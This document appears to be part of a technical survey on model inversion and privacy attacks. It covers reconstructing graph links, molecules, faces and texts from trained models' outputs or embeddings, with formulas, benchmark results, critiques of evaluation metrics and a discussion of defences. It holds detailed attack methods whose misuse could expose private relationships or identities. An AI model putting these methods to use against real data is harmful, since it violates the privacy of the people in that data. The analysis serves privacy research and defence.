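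GraphMI, which Zhang and colleagues first published in 2021, does this. It puts the values for all n pairs into one vector a, starts them at zero, and minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a) + α · S(a) + β · ‖a‖₂, with every entry of a between 0 and 1

Here ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy between node i's true label and the target model's prediction on the candidate graph. S is the feature smoothness term,

S(a) = ½ Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ · ‖ xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ ‖²

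where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i. It adds a penalty for each link between nodes with different features. The last term, the length of the vector a, favours graphs with few links. After each gradient step, the attacker clips the values, setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. The default attack takes 100 steps.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. Suppose a paper u has the features (0.6, 0.4), where the first number stands for biology words and the second for physics words. Its true label is physics, and the model averages u with its linked nodes and picks the larger number. Without links, it wrongly picks biology. Linking u to a paper v with features (0, 1) at strength a gives the average

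(0.6, 0.4 + a) / (1 + a)

so the model picks physics once a exceeds 0.2, and the classification loss pushes the link up. A link to another physics paper w, with features (0.2, 0.8), would also correct the label, at any strength above 0.33. The smoothness term prefers w, whose squared distance from u is 0.32, compared with 0.72 for v. If u actually cites v, this term pulls the search towards the wrong paper.

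### What each term requires of real graphs

The classification term works if the true graph leads the model to the right labels. But even with the true graph, the target model classifies only about 80% of Cora's nodes correctly. For the other 20%, the search can lower the loss by adding false links that correct the model's mistakes.

The smoothness term works if linked nodes have similar features, as papers that cite each other tend to. Zhang and colleagues left to future work any graphs whose links mostly join dissimilar nodes. For graphs without node features, they gave each node a vector with a single 1 in a position unique to that node. These vectors are all equally far apart, so the term barely helps distinguish likely links from unlikely ones.

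The penalty on the length of a works if real graphs have few links, which most do, but it doesn't force each link to be clearly present or absent. The length is √10, or about 3.16, both for ten links at full strength and for a thousand links at strength 0.1.

Two more steps turn the result into a graph. The attacker first passes the candidate graph and the features through the target model up to its second-to-last layer, which gives a hidden state z for each node, and then scores every pair:

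sᵤᵥ = sigmoid(zᵤ · zᵥ)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues call this step a graph auto-encoder, but it needs no training because the encoder consists of the target model's own layers. The step relies on linked nodes having similar hidden states.

The attacker then estimates the density ρ, the share of pairs that are linked, from public graphs of the same kind. The attacker draws ρ · n links at random, favoring higher-scoring pairs, and repeats this 20 times. The draw with the lowest attack loss becomes the reconstructed graph.

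The scores are more useful as a ranking than as probabilities. ReLU outputs are never negative, so if an attacker applies the formula as printed, every pair scores at least 0.5. A real link would then be at most twice as likely to be drawn as an unlinked pair. Because unlinked pairs are so common, a typical draw on Cora would contain at most about 16 real links among its 5,429 pairs.

### What GraphMI recovered

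Zhang and colleagues trained each target model on the labels of 10% of the nodes, but gave the attacker the labels and features of every node. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen link above a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so random guessing scores 50%. Their baseline was the 2015 face search, adapted to graphs.

| Graph | Face search adapted to graphs | GraphMI |
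|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 74.7% | 86.8% |
| Citeseer (citations) | 69.3% | 87.8% |
| Polblogs (links between political blogs) | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| USA (air routes) | 59.4% | 80.6% |
| Brazil (air routes) | 63.8% | 86.6% |
| AIDS (chemical bonds) | 64.2% | 80.2% |

The adapted face search beat guessing on every graph, although pixel search had recovered no one from deep face-recognition networks. GraphMI's AUC was 10 to 23 points higher than the adapted search's. Part of that gain came from the auto-encoder step. Without it, GraphMI's AUC fell to 82.5% on Cora, 85.6% on Citeseer and 70.1% on Polblogs. The drop was largest on Polblogs, which has no node features, so the smoothness term helps little there.

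When features are informative, much of the attack's success comes from them. Ranking pairs of nodes by feature similarity, without using the target model, scored 80.3% on Cora and 88.9% on Citeseer, slightly more than GraphMI. GraphMI also still scored above 80% on Cora when the attacker had only 20% of the labels.

The researchers also compared the overall structure of the reconstructed and private graphs. They measured how often each node's neighbours are linked to each other and how many shortest paths run through the node, sorted the nodes into ten bins, and compared the bins. The similarity was above 98% for both measures on every graph. This is weak evidence of recovery, because in a large graph with few links most nodes have values near zero and fall into the lowest bin. Two such graphs can look alike by these measures without sharing any links, and the researchers report no score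 for a random graph of the same density.

Later attacks keep the relaxation and change the other terms. HomoGMI, from *Model Inversion Attacks on Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2023), adds terms for first-order proximity (between directly linked nodes) and second-order proximity (between nodes that share neighbours). HeteGMI, from the same paper, attacks graphs with several types of node, such as authors, papers and conferences. Its proximity term uses meta-paths, which are fixed sequences of node types such as author–paper–author.

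MC-GRA, the attack in *Beyond Homophily*, addresses the undecided values directly. For each pair with link probability p, it adds the penalty

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes the search towards a decision. MC-GRA also adds random noise to the links during the search, which helps it leave poor solutions. In tests on three graphs, removing the penalty lowered AUC by about two to five points, and removing the noise lowered it by at most four. These are modest losses compared with the differences between graphs. For ranking links, then, the yes-or-no nature of the data seems to be less of an obstacle than the shortage of information about which of many plausible graphs is the true one.

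### Searching with labels only

Zhang and colleagues also attacked models that return only a label for each node. Their first method estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole graph:

ĝ = (n/q) Σⱼ [ L(a + μuⱼ) − L(a − μuⱼ) ] / (2μ) · uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random direction of length 1, μ is a small step, and q is the number of directions. The attacker cannot compute the classification loss from labels, so L uses the share of wrongly labelled nodes instead. With 100 directions per step and 100 steps, the researchers count 10,000 queries. The attack works only if the service accepts links of fractional strength.

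The other method, RL-GraphMI, adds whole links one at a time. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses one node, then a second node to link it to. It earns a reward of 1 if the target model's accuracy on the new graph is at least as high as before, and −1 otherwise. It stops when the graph has as many links as the estimated density implies.

| Graph | Pairs | Parameters known | Labels only, estimated gradient | Labels only, RL-GraphMI | Queries by RL-GraphMI |
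|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3,665,278 | 86.8% | 84.5% | 80.5% | 270,800 |
| Citeseer | 5,532,801 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 473,200 |
| Polblogs | 1,109,305 | 79.3% | 69.0% | 54.6% | 1,902,500 |
| USA | 707,455 | 80.6% | 66.7% | 55.2% | 1,359,900 |
| Brazil | 8,515 | 86.6% | 78.2% | 74.9% | 103,800 |

The small loss on Cora is surprising, because 100 random directions give little information about a gradient with 3.7 million entries. The cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is typically about √(q/n), or √(100 / 3,665,278) ≈ 0.005, so the two are almost at right angles. In face attacks, a generator reduces the search to a few hundred numbers, but GraphMI has no equivalent. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their search, but the bound includes a term that grows as (n + q)/q. That ratio is about 37,000 for Cora, and taking more steps doesn't reduce it.

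Node features probably explain most of the result. Cora and Citeseer have informative features, and feature similarity alone scored 80.3% and 88.9% on them. Polblogs and the USA network have no features, and the estimated-gradient attack scored 10 and 14 points below the white-box attack on them. Brazil has no features either, but its 8,515 node pairs are fewer than the 10,000 queries, and the gap was only eight points.

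RL-GraphMI has a different weakness, in that most of its rewards carry no information about whether a link is real. The agent earns the full reward whenever accuracy stays the same, and adding a single link rarely changes the accuracy over thousands of nodes. On Polblogs, it reached 54.6% after 1.9 million queries, barely above guessing.

### The cost of considering every pair

GraphMI computes a value for every pair of nodes at every step, so its running time grows as N²T for N nodes and T steps. On Cora, the white-box attack took only 29 seconds on one graphics processor. The version that estimates the gradient took 761 seconds and RL-GraphMI took 5,871 seconds, because their running times grow as N²qT and N²ΔT, where Δ is the number of links to add.

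A network of a million people contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Storing one four-byte number for each pair takes two terabytes, before the attacker computes any gradients. The search in a face attack does not grow this way, because the image stays the same size however many people the target model can recognize.

*Beyond Homophily* suggests limiting the search to each node's most similar nodes, to blocks of pairs between communities, or to sampled parts of the graph. With any of these limits, the attack can't recover a link between two nodes that it never considers as a pair. Even if an attacker cares about only a few people, GraphMI has to search the whole graph, because each node's prediction depends on its neighbours and on their neighbours.

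### Whether influential links are easier to recover

Zhang and colleagues argue that a link is easier to recover the more it affects the model's predictions. They define the influence of a link e as the accuracy the model loses when e is missing:

I(e) = accuracy with e − accuracy without e

Their theorem states that an attacker's advantage is at least as large for a link with greater influence. The proof starts from an earlier result for the best possible attacker on a single yes-or-no feature, whose advantage equals the probability that the model's output changes when that feature changes. Let p be the probability of a correct prediction with the link and q the probability without it. The proof writes the advantage as

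Adv = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

and shows that it grows with p − q.

That step holds only if p + q stays fixed, but both p and q vary between links. A link with p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 has an influence of 0.1, and the formula gives it an advantage of 0.5. Another link, with p = 1 and q = 0.8, has twice the influence but an advantage of only 0.2, which contradicts the theorem. The formula also treats the two predictions as independent, although they come from the same model. It gives a link that changes nothing, with p = q = 0.5, an advantage of 0.5, although the earlier result makes it zero.

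The experiment is more persuasive than the proof. On Cora, GraphMI ranked the 5% most influential links with an AUC of nearly 100%. Measuring every link's influence would have taken too long, so the researchers identified influential links with existing algorithms that search for those whose removal most harms a model's accuracy. But in a citation network, these links probably join papers from the same subfield with similar vocabulary, and GraphMI's smoothness term favours such links whatever their influence. Comparing influential and uninfluential links between equally similar papers could show whether influence or similarity explains the result.

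*Beyond Homophily* proves that no attack can recover more information about the links than the attacker's observations contain. If a link has no effect on the model or its outputs, the attacker can only guess whether it exists from outside knowledge, such as the features of the two nodes.

### Links from released node embeddings

Some organizations release an embedding for each node but keep the model and the graph private. The attacker then can't run candidate graphs through the model, but may not need to. DeepWalking Backwards, an attack from 2021, works on embeddings from DeepWalk, which takes random walks along the links of a graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on the walks.

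DeepWalk's vectors approximately encode a table of pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two nodes appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) · p(v)) ]

In the simplest case, "together" means one step apart on a walk. A long walk over a graph with m links crosses each link equally often in each direction, so p(u, v) is 1/(2m) for linked nodes and 0 for others. It visits node u with probability dᵤ/(2m), where dᵤ is the number of its links. Substituting these gives

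aᵤᵥ = dᵤ dᵥ · exp(PMI(u, v)) / (2m)

An attacker who knows the table and the number of links each node has can therefore calculate the links. If "together" covers several steps, each entry mixes direct links with longer paths, which the attacker has to separate. According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack either solves a linear system or searches for a graph whose table matches, and it requires the number of nodes and the number of links each node has. *Beyond Homophily* instead describes the attack as a decoder trained on auxiliary graphs, which does not fit a method that solves equations.

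The reconstruction can keep the graph's communities but lose individual links and the density of triangles (groups of three nodes that are all linked). A likely reason is that an embedding of perhaps 128 numbers per node can store only the strongest patterns in the table of links, which has one column per node, and those patterns tend to be communities. Such a reconstruction may be of little use to an attacker who wants to know whether two particular people are friends.

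MNEMON, from 2022, needs only the released embeddings and does not rely on a formula for how they were produced. Zhou and colleagues note that it requires no node features, no part of the private graph and no similar public graph. The attacker learns a measure of distance suited to the embeddings, uses it to build a first graph, and refines that graph with an auto-encoder. The attack recovers only the graph's structure, so without features or labels the attacker may not know whom the nodes represent.

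### When the nodes are unknown too

Other private datasets consist of many small graphs. A drug company might train a classifier on thousands of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, to predict which are active against a virus. An attacker who wants the molecules doesn't know how many atoms each one has or which elements they are, so the attacker has no list of atom pairs to check for bonds and has to generate whole graphs.

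The nodes of a graph also have no fixed order. A chain of three atoms numbered 1–2–3 has the links (1, 2) and (2, 3). If the first two atoms swap numbers, the same chain has the links (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the adjacency matrix changes for two of the three pairs of atoms. Training a decoder by comparing its output with the true matrix entry by entry would therefore treat a perfect reconstruction as mostly wrong. A molecule of 30 atoms has about 2.7 × 10³² possible numberings. Decoders for images and text avoid this problem because the pixels of a photograph and the words of a sentence have fixed positions.

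Graph classifiers usually pool the node vectors into one embedding for the whole graph. This embedding doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered. Zhou and colleagues describe a 2022 attack that trains decoders on public graphs and their pooled embeddings. The attack then uses a private graph's embedding to infer the graph's number of nodes, its density, whether it contains a given smaller graph, and its approximate structure. Knowing that a secret molecule contains a particular fragment could be valuable to a competitor, even without the exact arrangement of the atoms.

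Recovering a graph exactly from its embedding can be impossible even with unlimited computing power. The hydrocarbons decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbon atoms joined by eleven bonds. Decalin has two six-sided rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-sided rings joined by a bond. Each carbon in one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same number of carbon neighbours, and those neighbours match in the same way. A message-passing network that receives only atom types and bonds therefore gives matching atoms the same vector at every layer, so the two molecules have identical pooled embeddings. By contrast, two different prompts to a text-generating language model almost never share their last hidden state.

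Keji and Dibbo (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, train generative adversarial networks for this task. They split each of three molecule and protein datasets in half, trained the target model on one half, and gave the other half to the attacker. In their graph-label conditioned attack, the attacker uses the target model to label their half of the graphs, then trains a generator to produce a new graph from one of these graphs, its label and random noise. In the embedding-label conditioned attack, the generator receives the target model's embedding of a graph in place of the graph, and an extra loss term rewards it for reproducing the original graph.

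On NCI1, a collection of 4,110 molecules, the graph-label attack reduced three measures of distance from the real graphs by roughly 48%, 31% and 50% compared with a variational auto-encoder, an older kind of generator. On the proteins, the improvements were smaller and the auto-encoder sometimes did better. Keji and Dibbo conclude that an adversary can reconstruct high-quality graphs with black-box access.

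Generating graphs that resemble real ones is a weaker result than recovering the private molecules. The measures compare the structure of generated and real graphs, and none counts how many private molecules the attack reproduced. In the graph-label attack, the target model supplies only one of two class labels, at most one bit per graph, and the attacker already holds thousands of molecules from the same source. The output's realism therefore probably comes mostly from the attacker's own data. The embedding-label attack gets more information from the target model, since an embedding depends on one particular molecule, but the reported scores do not show how often the attack recovers that molecule.

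## Comparing results: access, outside knowledge and measures of success

Attackers have recovered recognisable portraits from face classifiers, little beyond a star rating from review classifiers, and whole sentences from text embeddings. These studies differed in the type of data, the signals and outside knowledge available to the attacker, and the way success was measured. Any of these differences could explain why the results vary, so it helps to start by comparing attacks that use the same signal.

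### Class outputs

An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can search for an input that fits a chosen class. Smith and colleagues' best search had an attack accuracy of 96.9% on faces from FaceScrub. Text Revealer reached 34% on Yelp reviews, where guessing gives 20%, and GraphMI had an AUC of 86.8% on Cora's citations, where guessing gives 50%. All three attacks used the target model's gradients, so differences in access do not explain why the face attack exposed particular people and the review attack exposed no one.

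The labels explain much more of the difference in results, because a face class is one person while a star rating covers thousands of reviewers. A graph neural network returns a class for every node, and that class depends partly on the node's links. On Cora, the attacker therefore has 2,708 outputs that all carry information about one private graph.

Attacks on graphs can also work when the target model returns only class probabilities. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models that can classify nodes they did not see in training. The attacker submits each node's features without its neighbours and receives its class probabilities. For each pair of nodes, the attacker combines the two sets of probabilities and feeds the result to a small neural network that predicts whether the nodes are linked. The attacker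 trains this network on a second graph with known links, using a substitute for the target model. Across six graphs of papers, products and music listeners, AUC ranged from 0.768 to 0.877.

The query in this attack contains no links, so the probabilities can depend only on the node's features and the model's parameters. The attack probably works because linked nodes tend to belong to the same class, and the target model predicts a node's class well. Attacking a classifier trained on the same nodes without any links would test this. If that attack did equally well, the probabilities would reveal which nodes are alike, but nothing more specific about which ones are linked.

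### Faces from embeddings

Attackers recovered far more text from embeddings than from class outputs, and face-recognition systems allow the same comparison for images. These systems usually store an embedding of each enrolled person's photograph and accept a new photograph if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the stored one exceeds a threshold. The operator can enrol new people without retraining the model, so the faces at risk need not be in its training data.

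Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, reconstruct a face from a stolen embedding e. They use a diffusion model G, which turns random noise z into a portrait, and solve

maximize over z: cos(F(G(z)), e), with z close to its starting value

where F is the recognition model. The vec2text attack maximizes the same cosine for text, so the two attacks have the same goal and the same kind of signal.

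The attacker first prepares 1,000 noise samples that each produce a detectable face, and can reuse them for every target. The attacker then computes the faces' embeddings and keeps the three samples whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding e. With white-box access, the attacker adjusts each of the three samples with up to 100 gradient steps. The search stops once the cosine similarity to e reaches about 0.98 or 0.99, the highest value that two real photographs of one person reach under the same recognition model.

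Vec2text needs no such limit, because a cosine of 1.00 is good evidence that every word is right. For faces, Wang and colleagues found that continuing to optimise after the cosine passed their threshold barely raised it further and made *other* recognition models less likely to recognise the person. The extra steps had begun to exploit quirks of the attacked model, as a pixel search does. Text can't be adjusted in such small steps, because every change replaces a whole token.

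They measured success by comparing each reconstruction with other photographs of the same person and averaging the results over four recognition models, including the attacked one. On LFW, a set of photographs from the internet, the match rate ranged from 74.51% to 94.72%, depending on which model they attacked. They also asked ten people which of three similar-looking candidates a reconstruction showed. The participants were right 80.5% of the time on LFW, compared with 33% for guessing.

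An attacker without the recognition model's parameters can do nearly as well as one who has them by using a better generator. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) starts from Arc2Face, a public model trained on 42 million pictures to draw a face from one particular recognition model's embeddings. To attack a different recognition model, the attacker runs public photographs through both recognition models and fits a 512-by-512 matrix that converts the target's embeddings into the kind Arc2Face accepts.

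The text attack ALGEN follows the same plan, with a linear translation followed by a decoder that the attacker already has. With 1,000 photographs, the face adapter trained in 0.63 seconds, and the attacked system accepted 93.60% of the reconstructions from embeddings of ArcFace, a common recognition model, and 57.80% of those from RepVGG, a weaker one. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN's reconstructions scored 38 to 46 out of 100 for shared word order. These results are about as close as published work comes to testing the same attack on two kinds of data, but the decoders are very unequal, and ALGEN's was trained on 150,000 sentences. The measures also differ, since a recognition system tolerates errors that a word-by-word comparison counts.

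Acceptance by the attacked system is a generous test, because the system compares the reconstruction with the embedding the attacker stole. With adapters trained on 60,000 photographs, RepVGG accepted 67.11% of the reconstructions on LFW but only 58.07% of genuine photographs of the enrolled people. A reconstruction built to fit the stored embedding can match it better than a new photograph of the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues ran a harder test, in which five other recognition models accepted between 52.54% and 92.40% of the faces recovered from ArcFace embeddings.

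The reconstructions often had the wrong age and sometimes the wrong ethnicity, and they were poor for extreme poses and expressions. This fits the purpose of a face embedding, which should stay the same when a person turns their head or grows older. A text embedding has no comparable need to stay the same when a surname changes.

What an attacker can recover also depends on the size of the embedding relative to the input. An embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits each holds 16,384 bits, or two kilobytes, so it can store a 32-token text exactly, which takes only 476 bits. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.57 million bits, and lossless compression cannot shrink an arbitrary photograph to two kilobytes, so the embedding cannot store one exactly, however the developer trained the encoder.

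| Signal | Images | Text | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class output | A typical picture of the class, which is a portrait if the class is one person | A typical text for the label | A ranking of likely links |
| Embedding | A person's face, with unreliable age, pose and expression | Exact wording for many short texts | Communities, with many individual links lost |

Access to embeddings instead of class outputs makes the largest difference for text. For faces, it changes who is at risk more than what an attacker can recover, because each class in a face classifier already corresponds to one person.

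### What the attacker knew beforehand

Face attackers have an excellent prior that they can reuse. Wang and colleagues trained their generator from scratch on 28,000 portraits in about 16 hours on one graphics processor, then used it to attack all four recognition models. The portraits were of celebrities and unbalanced by race and age, but success fell by at most 1.3 percentage points when the team attacked ArcFace embeddings of LFW subsets made up of racial minorities or older people.

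For text, a general language model can write fluently about most subjects. This makes reconstruction easier, but it also lets the attacker fill gaps with plausible guesses that are not based on the stolen signal.

Graph attackers, who have no such general model, rely on simple rules, such as that linked nodes have similar features, or on a second graph with known links. Wu and colleagues took their second graph from the other half of the same network. They report that using one from a different source had only a slight effect, which suggests that the rule that similar nodes are linked carries over between networks of these kinds.

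A good prior can make an attack look more successful than it is. Researchers can check for this by running the attack without the target model and seeing how much of the score remains.

| Attack | Measure | Without the target model | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from a classifier (GMI) | Attack accuracy | 0% | 28% to 46% |
| Faces from ArcFace embeddings (DiffMI, LFW) | Match with other photographs | 0.06% | 94.72% |
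| Yelp reviews from a classifier (Text Revealer) | Attack accuracy | 22.16% | 34.22% |
| Citations in Cora (GraphMI) | AUC | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Citations in Citeseer (GraphMI) | AUC | 88.9% | 87.8% |

For faces, nearly all of the attack's success came from the target model. The prior contributed somewhat more on CelebA-HQ than on LFW. When Wang and colleagues attacked FaceNet, random faces matched the target 4.50% of the time on CelebA-HQ and 0.91% on LFW. LFW is the cleaner test because the generator had trained on CelebA-HQ.

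On Citeseer, feature similarity alone beat GraphMI by 1.1 points. This gap is within the variation between repeated runs, which suggests that the target model added nothing measurable. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GraphMI, attribute this result to Citeseer's richer features, which cover 3,703 words compared with 1,433 for Cora. On AIDS, a set of molecules with only four features per atom, feature similarity scored 73.1% and GraphMI 80.2%.

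Wu and colleagues ran the same check on all six of their networks. The attacker learned to predict links from node features alone, from the target model's class probabilities alone, or from both:

| Network | Features only | Class probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.748 | 0.859 | 0.876 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.889 |
| DBLP (citations) | 0.692 | 0.781 | 0.834 |
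| Photo (products bought together) | 0.813 | 0.877 | 0.892 |
| Computers (products bought together) | 0.821 | 0.817 | 0.869 |
| LastFM (mutual followers) | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.883 |

An attacker who already has the features gains between 0.013 (Pubmed) and 0.142 (DBLP) from the target model's outputs. All three citation networks are the same general kind of graph, so the type of data cannot explain that range. The two Cora results cannot be combined, because Wu and colleagues used a different version of the network, with 2,995 papers.

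Studies of attacks on text embeddings often do not check how much the attack recovers without the correct embedding. Elaasar and Lopes, for instance, did not run their attack with no embedding, or with shuffled embeddings that pair each text with another text's vector. Anything the attack still recovered in such a test would come from its training. Training alone would probably add little to exact-match rates on varied text, since a language model has almost no chance of guessing a particular sentence word for word. It could matter for their health questions, where many texts share an opening, and it would matter most for measures that give partial credit.

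### Attack accuracy and the judging classifier

An attack accuracy of 93%, an exact-match rate of 92% and an AUC of 87% measure different things, so their similar values don't mean that the attacks were similarly successful. Random guessing has an attack accuracy of 0.1% when the classifier covers 1,000 people, an exact-match rate of practically zero on sentences, and an AUC of 50%. Attack accuracy is measured on pictures, exact match on whole texts and AUC on pairs of nodes. Zhou and colleagues describe MIBench, a benchmark that runs attacks under common conditions, but it covers only images, and there is no shared scale for the three kinds of data.

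Attack accuracy isn't a fixed scale even for faces, because it depends on the classifier that judges the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues scored the same saved pictures with two judging classifiers. One was the usual Inception-v3 network. The other had the same design, but they had trained it on pictures altered to fool it, a technique called adversarial training, which pushes a network to rely on features that people can see. They attacked three face classifiers trained on FaceScrub:

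| Training of the target model | Standard judging classifier | Adversarially trained judging classifier | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| Mild adversarial training | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |

By the standard judging classifier, the ordinary model leaked almost twice as much as the model with the strongest adversarial training. The order reversed under the other judging classifier, where the strongly trained model scored 0.901 on the same pictures, up from 0.430. The last column shows the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real photographs, measured with a third network, FaceNet. By that measure, the three models are fairly similar.

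Smith and colleagues treat neither judging classifier as correct. They suggest that an ordinary network recognises people partly by patterns too faint for a viewer to notice. An attack on an ordinary target model can reproduce those patterns, and an ordinary judging classifier scores the attack higher for them. That classifier may also miss facial structure that a person would recognise. The two classifiers disagreed less on CelebA for the ordinary target model, whose score moved only from 0.459 to 0.518.

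The problem also affects attacks on embeddings. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed LFW faces from FaceNet embeddings, FaceNet matched 98.56% of the reconstructions to other photographs of the right person. PartialFace, a recognition model that was not used in the search, matched 59.92%. Wang and colleagues also average the results of several judging models, which reduces the influence of any one of them, and their tests with people are a useful check on all the models.

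### Exact match and word overlap

An exact-match rate counts the texts that an attack recovers in full. It is easy to interpret but ignores near misses, so researchers often add BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the reconstruction shares with the original. If pₙ is the share of the reconstruction's n-word runs that also occur in the original, then

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

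where b is 1 unless the reconstruction is shorter than the original, in which case it lowers the score. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

An invented example shows how poorly BLEU can measure privacy loss. Suppose the private question is "what are the symptoms of kidney failure" and an attack returns "what are the symptoms of vitamin deficiency". Five of seven words match, as do four of six two-word runs, three of five three-word runs and two of four four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/7, and its fourth root gives a BLEU of 61, although the attack got the illness wrong. Another attack returns "what are the signs of kidney failure", which reveals the illness but gets a BLEU of 0, because every four-word run contains the changed word and so none matches.

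Studies usually pool the counts over many texts, which avoids such zeros but doesn't fix the underlying problem. An attacker who knows only that health questions tend to begin with "what are the symptoms of" would still get a good deal of credit.

The measures can also rank encoders differently. On paraphrased instructions, Elaasar and Lopes recovered 12.6% of texts exactly from Mistral's encoder and 8.1% from GTR-base, but BLEU was 13.8 for Mistral's encoder and 24.4 for GTR-base. The attack on Mistral's encoder recovered more texts perfectly, but its failed attempts were probably further from the original. A third measure, BERTScore, compares vectors that a language model computes for the words in their context. It was above 87 out of 100 for all three encoders on every kind of prose, including sets where the attack recovered fewer than one text in ten exactly. It is hard to judge how impressive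 87 is without knowing the score for two unrelated prompts.

None of these measures counts recovered names, numbers or diagnoses, which are what a victim would usually worry about.

### AUC and the rarity of links

AUC measures how well an attack ranks linked pairs of nodes above unlinked ones, but not how many of the links it predicts would be real. Zhang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both tested each attack on all the real links and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs, but in a real network unlinked pairs vastly outnumber links.

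Suppose an attack on Cora finds 90% of the real links and wrongly flags 10% of the unlinked pairs. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are really linked:

| | Balanced test | All pairs in Cora |
|---|---|---|
| Real links | 5,429 | 5,429 |
| Unlinked pairs | 5,429 | 3,659,849 |
| Real links flagged | 4,886 | 4,886 |
| Unlinked pairs flagged | 543 | 365,985 |
| Precision | 90% | 1.3% |

The attack is the same in both columns. In general, if a share π of pairs are linked, and the attack flags a share t of the links and a share f of the unlinked pairs, then

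precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

On Cora, π is about 0.0015. An attack that finds 90% of the links can wrongly flag only about 0.13% of the unlinked pairs if half of the pairs it flags are to be real links. Larger networks are usually harder to attack. Pubmed has 44,324 links among about 194 million pairs, so an attack that found 90% of the links and wrongly flagged 10% of the unlinked pairs would have a precision of about 0.2%.

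A precision of 1.3% is about nine times better than picking pairs at random, but an attacker trying to recover the whole network would find that almost all the flagged pairs were wrong. An attacker who already suspects that two particular people are linked starts from a much higher π, so the same evidence could be enough to confirm the link.

AUC doesn't change with the proportion of links, but some measures that researchers report with it do. One is average precision, which averages the precision at each point down the ranking. GraphMI's average precision on Cora was 88.3% in the balanced test, but it would be far lower over all pairs.

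AUC can even be higher for the less dangerous attack. The attack in the table, which only sorts pairs into flagged and unflagged, has an AUC of 0.90. An attack that ranked a tenth of the real links above every unlinked pair and ordered everything else at random would have an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely better than guessing, yet its top 543 pairs would all be real links. Researchers could tell the two apart by reporting how many links each attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1%, though on Cora even that rate would mean about 3,660 wrong pairs.

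## Defences for each kind of data, and attacks adapted to them

Developers can defend a model by removing private information from the signal the attacker sees, or by leaving it there and disrupting the method the attacker uses to find it. Both defences lower attack accuracy, so researchers can't tell them apart by testing one fixed attack. They can learn more from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and changes the method to suit it.

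### Image defences that stop the search early

When an attacker searches for person 17's face on an undefended classifier, a rising score means the reconstruction is getting closer to the real person. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues studied three defences that weaken this link by changing how the developer trains the classifier. BiDO adds a penalty that makes the inner layers depend less on the picture and more on its label. MIDRE erases random patches of the training pictures. Negative label smoothing makes the classifier extremely confident by training it towards targets slightly above 1 for the correct label and slightly below 0 for the others. Attackers can also use negative label smoothing as a search loss.

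All three defences made the classifier overconfident about people outside its training data. On these people's faces, the highest class probability averaged 0.42 for an ordinary classifier, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. Zhang and colleagues also trained eight versions of each defence with similar test accuracy. Within each defence, attacks were less accurate against versions that were more confident about these faces, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

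The search starts from random faces made by a generator, which also show strangers. On a defended classifier, wide regions of the latent space score highly for person 17, including regions where the faces show other people. The search enters one of these regions early. Once the score nears 1, the gradient shrinks and the reconstruction stops far from the target.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the confidence directly by dividing every logit by a temperature T before computing probabilities. A higher T softens the scores without changing any predicted label. Raising T from 4 to 35 lowered a defended classifier's average confidence about strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% to 84%. Sharpening an ordinary classifier's scores lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. An attacker who has the parameters can also divide the logits, and so can remove most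 of the protection seen in this test.

Early saturation may be only part of the explanation. The standard attack, PPA, uses a Poincaré distance that divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, so scaling the logits by a temperature doesn't change the search steps. If Zhang and colleagues kept this default loss, the softening can only have helped PPA choose its starting codes and final images, which it ranks by probability. That ranking helps little when almost every face scores close to 1.

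The overconfidence also makes the classifier less reliable. A face-recognition system should reject people it doesn't know, usually by setting a threshold on the score. With a threshold that accepted 95% of photographs of known people, the ordinary classifier also accepted 19% of strangers, while the one trained with negative label smoothing accepted 98%. On a police watchlist, each error could match an innocent person to a suspect.

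### A better search against the same defences

In October 2026, a month before *Confidently Wrong* appeared, Smith and colleagues showed that an improved search recovers more from defended classifiers. They made the same changes to PPA as on undefended networks, taking steps ten times larger and using cross-entropy as the loss, either ordinary or with negative label smoothing. The smoothed loss uses the defence's own technique in the attack. Its gradient on the target logit is about −0.06 at p = 0.99 and still about −0.05 at p = 0.9999, where ordinary cross-entropy gives −0.0001.

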